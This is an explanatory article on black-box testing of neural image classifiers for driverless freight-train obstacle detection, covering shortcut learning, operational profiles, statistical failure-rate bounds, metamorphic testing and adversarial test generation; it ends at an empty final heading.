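# Black-box testing of neural image classifiers for safety-critical use

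## What a black-box test of an image classifier can observe

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns the name of its category. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from example images rather than from a programmer. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, as in a hospital or on a railway, somebody has to check the classifier before it is used. In a black-box test, the tester feeds images to the finished classifier and examines only its outputs. The usual result is the fraction of images classified correctly.

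A classifier can score well on average and still have two weaknesses. It may rely on a feature that only happened to accompany the right answer in the example pictures. It may also fail in situations that occur in use but are rare in those pictures.

### How a classifier arrives at an answer

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, which pass through successive layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a node with weights 4 and 1 receives the inputs 0 and 1 and passes on 1, while its neighbour, with weights 0 and −2, computes −2 from the same inputs and passes on 0. The last layer has one node for each category, and the label is the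 category whose node has the largest value.

Many classifiers also turn these final values into probabilities. The common method, softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each value and divides each result by the sum of the results. Final values of 2 for "obstacle" and 1 for "clear track" become 0.73 and 0.27. An operator can choose how high the obstacle probability must be for the system to raise an alarm. Lowering this threshold reduces missed obstacles but increases false alarms. Although the outputs are called probabilities, softmax does not ensure that answers marked 0.73 are right 73 per cent of the time.

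The weights come from training. People attach the correct label to each of many images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to the labels. Engineers usually split the labelled images at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test images are new to the network but of the same kind as the training images.

An image classifier has no written specification to test against. For a brake controller, engineers can specify the distance a train needs to stop from a given speed, and a tester can compare that distance with what the controller does. But nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the intended solution to complex problems as "mostly impossible to formalise", which is why engineers use examples instead. The examples define the correct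 answer only for the images in the collection. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the safety of a trained component depends on complete and unbiased training data as well as on correct software, and that the European railway standards give no guidance on checking such a component.

Testers of ordinary software can group inputs that follow the same path through the code and try a few from each group. Peleska and colleagues point out that such groups are hard to justify for a neural network, because people often group images differently from a trained network. Two photographs of a man on the track may look interchangeable to the tester but produce opposite outputs. Mathematical proof would avoid this problem, but Huang and colleagues found in 2018 that proof methods either worked only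 on small networks or gave approximate answers. Testing works on full-size networks but proves nothing about untested images.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Black-box testing uses only the images given to the classifier and the outputs it returns. White-box testing uses full knowledge of the network's weights, structure and activations (the values at its nodes while it processes an image). Grey-box testing uses part of that knowledge. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare black-box access to being allowed to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to being allowed to crash-test it and inspect every component.

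A classifier's probabilities are a borderline case for black-box testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a network's sampling probabilities as grey-box information. For a classifier built into a product, the product's own interface is a more practical dividing line. A black-box tester may record the probabilities if the classifier passes them to a train's control computer, but not if it passes only "obstacle" or "clear", because the probabilities are then internal information.

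Testers often have only black-box access because nobody will give them more. Suppliers treat the training procedure and the weights as trade secrets, and Cen and Alur cite a Californian privacy law whose section on risk assessments expressly does not require businesses to disclose such secrets. Wider access also creates security risks, and training images may show identifiable people. A railway that buys a finished detector may receive only an interface that accepts images and returns reports. Regulators and journalists whom the supplier did not hire can judge more freely than the supplier's own staff, but they usually have less access.

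Black-box testing also has advantages. It provides evidence about the actual network that will run on the train, which the training data cannot do because the same data can produce many networks that behave differently. Testers can also use the same procedure on products from several suppliers and keep using it when the architecture changes. Cen and Alur therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit, though they concede that it is not always enough. Casper and colleagues emphasize this limitation. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers choose them by rules of thumb, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

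### The freight train without a driver

Driverless metro trains, such as those running in Paris since 1998, use closed lines where barriers keep people off the track. Freight trains on the open network lack this protection. Peleska and colleagues examine a freight train with no driver or other staff on board. Its obstacle detector has to report people, fallen trees and cars standing on closed level crossings. It does not have to report other trains, because the signalling system keeps trains apart. It should also distinguish an obstacle on its own track from one on the neighbouring track, and estimate the distance to the obstacle, which determines whether the ordinary brakes are enough or the train needs its emergency brakes. Part of this detector could be a camera with an image classifier. Peleska and colleagues do not think any available technology is reliable enough to detect obstacles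 alone, and they found experimental evidence only for speeds up to 120 km/h.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to report an obstacle that is present, which impairs safety because the train continues towards it. A false positive is a report of an obstacle that is not there, which makes the train brake unnecessarily and impairs only availability. However, frequent false alarms will tempt operators to raise the alarm threshold, which increases false negatives.

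The example is close to practice, as Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn have run a driverless Mireo passenger train from its depot to its departure station on an open network, using on-board systems to detect obstacles. According to Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania*, commercial service will not follow immediately because the results are to inform standards first and authorisation procedures later.

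Under EU regulation 402/2013, a manufacturer may take a simplified path to approval if the vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the train driver it replaces. This comparison requires data on driver performance, and little had been published. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) supplied 711 measurements from controlled experiments, covering reaction time and distance to the obstacle for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts.

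### Clever Hans and the shortcut

Hans was a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen concluded that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans could answer when strangers asked the questions, which ruled out fraud by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, but he could not answer when the questioner did not know the solution. He got 50 answers out of 56 right when he could see the questioner, and 2 out of 35 when he could not. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans stopped tapping at that cue.

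Pfungst's experiment on the horse Clever Hans, published in 1907, was a black-box test. He could not observe how the horse produced its answers, so he changed the conditions one at a time and counted the correct answers. An earlier commission had rightly concluded that nobody was cheating, but it missed the cue the horse was responding to.

Machine-learning researchers call a classifier that gives correct answers for the wrong reason a "Clever Hans" classifier, after the horse. A spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned from a spurious correlation, that works on data similar to the training data but fails on other data.

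Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when they broke the link between position and shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. These rules give the same answers on any test picture with the same arrangement, so testing on more such pictures would not show which rule the network had learned.

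Objects and backgrounds can be correlated in natural photographs even when nobody arranged them that way. Cows mostly stand on grass, for example, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. A network has also labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. In a system that detects animals on a railway, missing the cow would be a false negative and reporting the sheep would be a false positive.

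Suppose a supplier films its own staff, in orange safety vests, to stand in for people on the track, and the classifier learns to recognise a person by the orange patch between the rails. The held-back test images come from the same filming days, so the classifier scores well on them, but in service it misses a child in a grey coat. The supplier can rule out this error by filming people in other clothes, but only if someone realises that the vests could be a problem. Researchers have documented less obvious shortcuts in medical images.

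### Rare cases and how to describe them

A rare case is a kind of input that seldom occurs in the data but that the system must handle in use. For a camera that mostly films empty rails, a person on the track is a rare case. Public collections of railway images remain small. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) lists several sets, including one drawn from 530 video sequences and another with 22,302 annotated images of people. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) added 12,205 frames with 33,556 marked persons, all from one test centre in Görlitz, and judged the public data insufficient and far behind that for roads. In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) created synthetic images of people, animals, rocks and vehicles on the track because existing collections did not meet the need. Synthetic images can show scenes no one would stage,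 but they may also contain regularities of their own that a network can learn to use as a shortcut.

Testers need a unit smaller than the whole test set to describe where a classifier fails. A subgroup is a set of images that share a describable property, such as a person in snow at dusk. A systematic error is a high error rate on one subgroup whose images a person would label easily. Average accuracy over the whole test set can easily stay high despite such an error. If 20 of 10,000 obstacle images show a person in snow at dusk, and the classifier misses all 20 and nothing else, it still detects 99.8 per cent of the obstacles.

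The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Peleska and colleagues divide it into scenery (stations, tunnels, level crossings), environmental conditions such as weather and light, and dynamic elements, which here means the obstacles. The domain sets limits but does not give frequencies. The operational profile records how often different inputs occur in actual use. For example, a classifier might miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 20 in snow, and be used on two railway lines with the same design domain. On a coastal line where 1 per cent of encounters with obstacles happen in snow, it would miss about 1.5 in 1,000. On a mountain line where 30 per cent happen in snow, it would miss about 16 in 1,000.

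All of these counts require a test oracle, which is a source of the correct output for each test image. A tester who has put a dummy on the rails already knows the correct output. For footage from ordinary service, someone has to label the frames, and if that person and the classifier both miss a figure in the fog, the test will record the classifier's "clear" as correct. Some frames have no obvious correct label. For example, a man standing a metre from the rail may be a track worker waiting for the train to pass.

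Railways measure safety by the hazard rate, the expected number of dangerous failures of the whole system per hour of operation. Peleska and colleagues take 10⁻⁷ per hour as tolerable for their detector, which is one failure in ten million hours, or roughly 1,100 years of continuous running by a single train. This figure corresponds to the second-strictest railway safety level. They justify it by arguing that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train, though they make an exception for dangerous goods. The figure is not yet an official limit, but they expect the official one to be no stricter.

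A black-box test produces errors per image, which someone has to convert into dangerous failures per hour. If a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours and its detector misses 1 obstacle in 100, a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. That is a hundred times more often than the target of once in 10 million hours. To meet the target on its own, the detector could miss no more than 1 obstacle in 10,000.

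### Four views of "safe enough"

Researchers and engineers disagree about what evidence should persuade a railway to use such a classifier. Some think testers should sample images in the proportions of the operational profile, count the errors and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. This takes very many images when the permitted rate is very low. Others would concentrate on images built to make the classifier fail, because a representative sample contains few hard ones. A third group considers outputs alone insufficient and wants testers to have the weights and activations, so that they can investigate which features the network uses. Safety engineers tend to judge the train as a whole, including its other sensors, brakes and operating rules, and to ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

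They disagree about whether a black-box test can reveal a spurious correlation that nobody suspected, and whether testers can cover the rare cases and measure how much they have covered. They also disagree about whether access to the network's internals reveals more in practice than outputs do, and how far an assessor can combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement about the train.

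## The case for measuring a failure rate on representative images

Railways set a tolerable hazard rate for the train, so advocates of measurement want the obstacle detector to meet a numerical target too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider it unreasonable to exempt software from quantitative requirements when people quantify the rest of the risk. An engineer cannot calculate the total risk from brakes, signalling and software without a figure for the software. Engineers must often also show that they have made risks as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that those who merely follow a standard when they could have estimated reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

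A trained network can have a failure rate even though it always gives the same output for the same image. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli accepted that software is either correct or incorrect, but pointed out that its surroundings supply the inputs at random. For example, chance decides whether a train next meets a cow in sunshine or a man in fog. If the network always detects the cow and always misses the man, its failure rate is the share of encounters that resemble the one with the man.

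A measured failure rate includes errors whatever their cause. If the detector has learned the orange-vest shortcut, a tester who samples people as they really appear near the line will photograph mostly coats and dark jackets, and will count the misses even without suspecting the vests. A shortcut that works everywhere the train runs would go unnoticed, just as Clever Hans would have kept answering correctly as long as every questioner knew the answer. On this view such a shortcut is harmless, because it causes no missed obstacles, and those are what hurt people on the track.

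Other kinds of evidence are hard to turn into a frequency of accidents. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and found that engineers still did not agree on what reliability follows from the practices recommended in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Some practitioners whom they respect reject probabilities for design faults and call for better practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices requires an argument about which would lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a probabilistic argument. One could give the same reply to an inspector who finds that a network responds to the right part of the picture.

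### From clean tests to an upper limit

Let p be the probability that the classifier misses the obstacle in a randomly chosen test. It detects the obstacle with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the probability that it detects all n obstacles is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier completes n tests without a miss, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of such a result, equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

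In the earlier example, a detector working alone may miss at most 1 obstacle in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 tests without a miss for 95 per cent confidence, or 46,000 for 99 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives these figures in a table for software that acts on demand.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test method. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 20 series of 30,000 tests would produce no failures. This is not the probability that this particular detector is good enough, which also depends on how plausible a good detector was before the test. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer Bayesian methods, which start from a stated prior belief and update it with the results.

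If the classifier misses k obstacles, the tester looks for the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 0.05:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n images the classifier misses. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this limit in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it. For k = 0 it reduces to the calculation above. One miss in 30,000 tests raises the upper limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. To support the original claim, the tester would need about 47,000 tests if the classifier missed one image, 63,000 if it missed two, or 105,000 if it missed five.

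Allowing a few misses can still be sensible, because requiring none would reject many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a miss. The tester should fix the number of images and the permitted misses beforehand, because someone who keeps adding images until the limit looks favourable has more than a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad detector.

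### Why the Bremen calculation needs 367,702 images

Peleska and colleagues start from a much higher error rate. They expect even a thoroughly trained network to make errors on about 4 per cent of images, and calculate how many obstacle images a tester needs to measure a false-negative rate of that size precisely. Their upper limit is

p ≤ p̂ + 1/(2n) + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of obstacles missed in the test and n is the number of obstacle images. The square root is the standard deviation of p̂, which measures how much p̂ would vary between random sets of n images. The factor z sets the confidence level. For 99.9 per cent it is 3.090232, because a normal distribution has 0.1 per cent of its area more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The term 1/(2n) corrects for using a continuous distribution to approximate the number of misses, which is always a whole number.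 The formula has no lower limit because it is not a safety problem if the classifier misses fewer obstacles than estimated.

The last two terms add up to the margin of error, which Peleska and colleagues want to keep to 0.001. With p̂ = 0.04, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.0384, and the margin falls to 0.001 only when n reaches 367,702. The correction accounts for only about 1,000 of these images, and the square-root term accounts for the rest.

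The strict margin requires many images because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. A margin of 0.01 would take only about 3,800 images at the same confidence. Keeping the margin at 0.001 but lowering the confidence to 95 per cent would take about 105,000. Peleska and colleagues chose the small margin because their complete detection system stays within its hazard rate if the true miss rate is no more than 0.04, and they want the uncertainty to be small compared with 0.04. With this margin, a measured rate of 0.04 could mean a true rate of 0.041, so a cautious assessor would want a measured rate of 0.039 or less.

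A classifier with a 4 per cent miss rate would fail on about 14,700 of these images. The required number of images is about thirty times the size of the Görlitz collection.

### What the calculations assume

Both calculations assume that the tester draws the images independently from the operational profile, that the labels are correct, and that the classifier does not change.

Video frames violate the first assumption. Suppose a camera takes 25 frames per second and films each obstacle for 20 seconds. A set of 30,000 frames then comes from only 60 encounters. A classifier that misses a figure in fog in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If the classifier is either right on every frame of an encounter or wrong on every frame, the tester has in effect carried out only 60 tests, and a result with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.9 per cent instead of 0.01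 per cent.

The results for frames of the same encounter usually agree only partly. The standard correction for clustered samples multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results for two of those frames. With 500 frames per encounter and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is multiplied by about 51. The Bremen margin would grow by a factor of √51, from 0.001 to about 0.007. Peleska and colleagues regard independence as the crucial problem, even for images that a person would consider unrelated.

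A tester can avoid the problem of successive frames by counting each encounter as one test. Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of inputs between two resets of a program as a single input, and a tester can treat a train's approach to an obstacle the same way. The detector fails the test if it has not raised the alarm by the time the train must start braking. Counting encounters is also closer to what the hazard rate measures, since one missed frame among 500 may do no harm. However, the tester then needs 30,000 encounters rather than 30,000 frames.

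The test images must also occur in the same proportions as in service. Ladkin and Littlewood require the two distributions to be identical, because a small difference can matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its normal function. If a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on, an operating history without the combination is no evidence of what happens at a new site where it occasionally occurs. On a railway, the difference may simply be snow, and a sound test on the coastal line of the earlier example would badly mislead the operator of the mountain line.

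When the labellers miss the same things as the classifier, the test doesn't count those failures, and the upper limit on the failure rate comes out too low. With three such misses, a test of 30,000 images appears to have no failures and gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000. Counting them would raise the limit to about 2.6 in 10,000. Some labels are also open to dispute, such as the label for a man standing a metre from the rail. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, include such cases in the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a given problem. Better data collection can reduce this error, but further training cannot.

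Finally, the result applies only to the version tested. A supplier who finds a miss will want to retrain the network, but retraining changes its weights and may introduce errors on images it used to classify correctly. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to ordinary software, where a bad fix can do unlimited damage. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A retrained classifier therefore needs a new test on fresh images, since the supplier may have retrained it on the old ones.

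Changes outside the network can also matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. An obstacle detector could similarly depend on a particular camera lens or image-compression setting without its developer knowing. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that statistical evaluation alone rarely gives enough confidence in safety software, and that knowledge of its internal workings rarely does either.

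### Estimating and using an operational profile

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measures reliability by the probability of misclassification per input. This is the total probability of all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, under the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use. Bensalem and colleagues show that it equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Ordinary test accuracy estimates it only if the test set matches the profile. Developers often collect balanced data instead, with similar numbers of images for each category, because they want the network to do well on every category.

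Zhao and colleagues demonstrate their method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to label points in a square. They divide the square into 62,500 small cells. To estimate the profile, they use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump on every recorded point and averages the humps, so that regions with many points receive a high probability. They then sample points within each cell to find the local error rate, multiply it by the cell's probability and add up the results:

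λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the error rate in that cell, and λ is the overall error rate. An upper confidence limit on λ accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates of Opᵢ and λᵢ.

The method is weak where data are missing. For a cell with no recorded points, Zhao and colleagues use the label that the network gives most often there, assuming that it does better than random guessing. A network that is consistently wrong in such a cell would therefore appear to be right. Photographs make the problem much worse because they have so many possible cells. Dividing each pixel's brightness range in half would create 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells for 100-by-100-pixel grey images. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet scale well and that labelled data are scarce.

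A railway could instead describe its profile by conditions that people can record, such as weather, light and type of location. If the miss rates are 1 in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 20 in snow, as before, a test set that is half snow would give an average of 25.5 in 1,000, which is wrong for both the coastal and the mountain line. But if the tester calculates a miss rate for each condition and weights the two by each line's share of snow, the results are correct for both lines. The tester can therefore photograph plenty of snow and still estimate the rate for a line where it seldom falls. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the chosen conditions, and an average within one of them can still hide a rare subgroup.

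Obstacles are hard to sample because trains rarely meet them. If a train meets one every 1,000 hours, 30,000 encounters take 30 million hours, or about 34 years for a hundred trains running day and night. Testers therefore have to stage or simulate most encounters and decide how often a child, a fallen tree or a stranded car should appear. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the results could then be doubted because the test equipment or the test oracle might be wrong. With camera images, the network may also respond differently to a simulated child in the rain than to a real one.

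### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has long required some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this requirement because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Justifying the requirement does not establish that anyone can show a system meets it.

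Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. If the system processes ten inputs per second, the permitted failure probability for each input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

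Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with a Bayesian calculation. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The chance that the system will run without failure for as long as it already has is therefore one half. An observer must see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another ten million is only about 1 in 10,000. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable would improve these odds, but then most of the confidence would come from that belief and very little from the test.

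IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. Littlewood and Strigini have since objected to readers who attribute to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

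An obstacle detector can take less time to test because it can miss an obstacle only when there is one. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement falls from over a million years at ten inputs per second to 16 days at one input per month. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to test and that someone must also check each answer. Still, even a detector working alone would only have to show a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters. A computer could process 30,000 stored images in under an hour at a tenth of a second each, but obtaining independent, representative and correctly labelled images would take far longer.

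### What one component has to achieve

The classifier also does not have to meet the failure rate required of the train. Littlewood and Strigini derive the requirement for a computer from an analysis of the larger system, which shows how often the computer's failures would lead to an accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) presents such an analysis for the freight train, working up from single detection channels to three independent two-channel modules and a voter. With this design, Peleska and colleagues consider a miss rate of 4 per cent acceptable for one classifier, 400 times the rate allowed for the lone detector in the earlier example. This higher rate is acceptable only if the channels fail independently.

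This reply also affects how much reliability a tester must seek. Peleska and colleagues reject an estimate that a tester would need 10¹³ images to demonstrate an error probability of 10⁻¹², because their design does not require such a classifier and they do not believe anyone can build one. As far as they knew in 2023, no available network or training method could guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues also thought learned models were unlikely to achieve extremely high reliability, because these models lack the specifications that make it possible for other software.

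There is little evidence for the 1 per cent figure. Peleska and colleagues base their assumption of about 4 per cent on an earlier comparison of image-classification networks by Sharma and colleagues, not on measurements from trains. In a later worked example, they assume 2 per cent for false negatives and 2 per cent for false positives. A score above 99 per cent on a public benchmark would not refute them, because their claim is about what can be guaranteed and benchmark images do not follow a railway's operational profile.

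A direct test of a particular classifier would be fairly small. If the classifier detected the obstacle in all of 688 independent encounters drawn from the profile, the upper limit on its miss rate would be below 1 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. With 2,000 encounters, it could miss seven and the upper limit would still be below 1 per cent.

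## The case for building tests that provoke failures

A classifier that misses every person in snow at dusk could pass the test of 2,000 encounters. If such people account for 20 in every 10,000 encounters, as in the earlier example, the test contains about four of them, and it permits seven misses. Most of the other encounters show obstacles that any reasonable detector finds. Many software testers would therefore stage 50 encounters with a person in snow at dusk, and would notice the problem after the first few. A random sample would need about 25,000 encounters to include 50 such people.

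The miss rate from the random test depends on the operational profile, even if the test counted the four misses correctly and the rate is still acceptable, as an advocate of measurement can argue. In a winter with five times as many such encounters, the same weakness would cause 1 miss in 100 encounters instead of 1 in 500. The staged failures remain valid evidence whatever the weather, and the supplier can learn from them what to fix, which it can't learn from a percentage.

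### Metamorphic testing

Tests built to provoke failures still need correct labels, and labeling thousands of new images is expensive. Testers call this the oracle problem. They usually address it with metamorphic testing, in which they change an image in a way that should not change its label, such as adding light fog, dimming it or rotating it slightly, and count how often the classifier's output changes.

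For the train camera, a valid relation is that adding thin haze must not change the output from "obstacle" to "clear". Suppose the classifier reports an obstacle in 1,000 photographs of people on the track, and a program adds thin haze to all of them. If 30 outputs change to "clear", the tester has found 30 failures without labelling any new images.

On a double-track line, it is invalid to require that moving a person sideways leave the output unchanged, though this relation may seem just as reasonable. The person may end up on the neighbouring track, where "clear" is the correct answer, and the test would then raise false alarms about a detector that is working properly. If a supplier retrained the network to satisfy the relation, the train would brake for people on the other track.

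Fog thick enough to hide the person is also a problem, so the tester has to limit its density. Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj (2021), in *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems*, say the system should give the same output as before after a slight change, but report an error after a severe one, such as a completely black image from a broken lamp. On a train, it would be dangerous for the system to answer "clear" when the image shows nothing.

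Wotawa and colleagues applied their image changes to five pictures and ran a ready-made object detector on the results. The detector handled added fog, rain, snow, shadow and sun, but mistook a dog for a kite in a darkened picture. They also scored how similar each altered picture was to its original, with 1 meaning identical. The foggy picture scored only 0.41, yet caused no errors. A picture with altered pixels scored 0.93, but the detector no longer recognised distant objects in it, which matter most for a train with a long braking distance. Five pictures are too few for a general conclusion, but the results suggest that a similarity score is a poor guide to which changes are harmless.

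Metamorphic testing detects only inconsistency between outputs. If the tester doesn't also check the original labels, a classifier that always answers "clear" passes every test. Adding haze to an image would not reveal that a classifier relies on orange vests to detect people, because the vest stays orange. To expose that shortcut, the tester needs a counterfactual image showing the same person in a grey coat.

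### Search guided by the outputs

A tester can also search for a harmful change instead of choosing one in advance. If the classifier returns probabilities, the tester can use them to tell whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Suppose a picture of a person on the track has an obstacle probability of 0.97 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The tester tries twenty small changes to fog, brightness and the position of the sun, and keeps the one that lowers the probability most, say to 0.91. Repeating this from each new picture might lower the probability to 0.78, 0.61 and then 0.46, which is below the threshold, so the classifier misses the person.

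A white-box tester can calculate from the weights which change to an image lowers the probability of the correct label fastest, but a black-box tester has to find that change by trial. This takes more queries, and the search may get stuck at an image where no small change lowers the probability further. According to *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), black-box methods rely on feedback from the outputs, while methods based on neuron coverage need access to the network's internals. If the detector returns only "obstacle" or "clear", the tester gets no such feedback until the label changes.

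### The feature-guided method of 2017

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents an early black-box method that needs only labels. The method finds the places in an image most likely to matter using SIFT, an older image-processing algorithm that detects conspicuously light or dark areas without a neural network. It then picks one of these areas, chooses a pixel in or near it, and sets that pixel to its highest or lowest value.

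The program treated the sequence of changes as a game and explored it with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries random continuations and returns more often to the promising ones. A continuation ended when the label changed or the image differed too much from the original. Misclassifications that needed fewer changes scored higher.

Wicker and colleagues tested the winning network of a public traffic-light competition, which was over 90 per cent accurate. Each image consisted of 37,632 values, three for each pixel. Changing fewer than five values on average changed the label, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. In one case, altering a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90 per cent confidence. When the researchers searched for changes that would produce the label "green", they succeeded on all of the roughly 500 images that the network had not already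 labelled green.

The method also came with a guarantee, which depends on how quickly the network's confidence can change. Let ħ be a number such that changing an image by a given amount never shifts the confidence by more than ħ times that amount. A network with such a limit is Lipschitz continuous. Let ℓ be the smallest difference in confidence between two images with different labels. The program then needs to check only a grid of images, whose pixel values differ from the original in steps of

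τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ

If no grid image within a chosen distance of the original has a different label, then no other image within that distance does either.

The guarantee therefore applies only to the surroundings of one image, and only if the search covers the whole grid. Wicker and colleagues estimate that ordinary photographs produce roughly 50,000¹⁰⁰ game states. In practice they stop the search after a set number of rounds without improvement, so the guarantee no longer holds. A black-box tester also has trouble finding ħ, because the guarantee needs an upper bound on ħ and any finite set of outputs gives only a lower bound.

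### Test generators of 2025 and 2026

Newer test generators search around many images at once, discard doubtful failures, or try to make the altered images look more natural. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) presents a tool that takes up to 2,000 correctly classified images and adds random noise of a fixed overall strength. The tool keeps every pixel within its permitted range, because a camera could not produce an image with pixel values outside that range.

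The tool discards any noisy image that lies within the permitted distance of two originals with different labels, because its correct label is uncertain. In one 20-minute run on a network that reads handwritten digits, this removed 279 of 15,573 apparent failures. For each failure, the tool also records the original label and the label the network gave instead. On a street-sign network with 98 per cent accuracy, it found 390 noisy pictures of an exclamation-mark warning sign that the network classified as crosswalk signs.

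Random noise seldom resembles what a camera captures outdoors. Other generators therefore use a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn the list back into an image. Changing the numbers can alter an object's shape or style instead of adding noise. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* creates new images by interpolating between such lists. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves each original image towards examples of other categories. On five datasets and ten networks, this method exposed more failures, and more varied ones, than earlier methods of the same type.

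Many of the images from the 2026 method stayed close to their originals, but their labels may still no longer be correct. If a tester moved a picture of a person towards a picture of empty track, the person might fade until "clear" became the right answer. Somebody would then have to check the images by eye, which metamorphic testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

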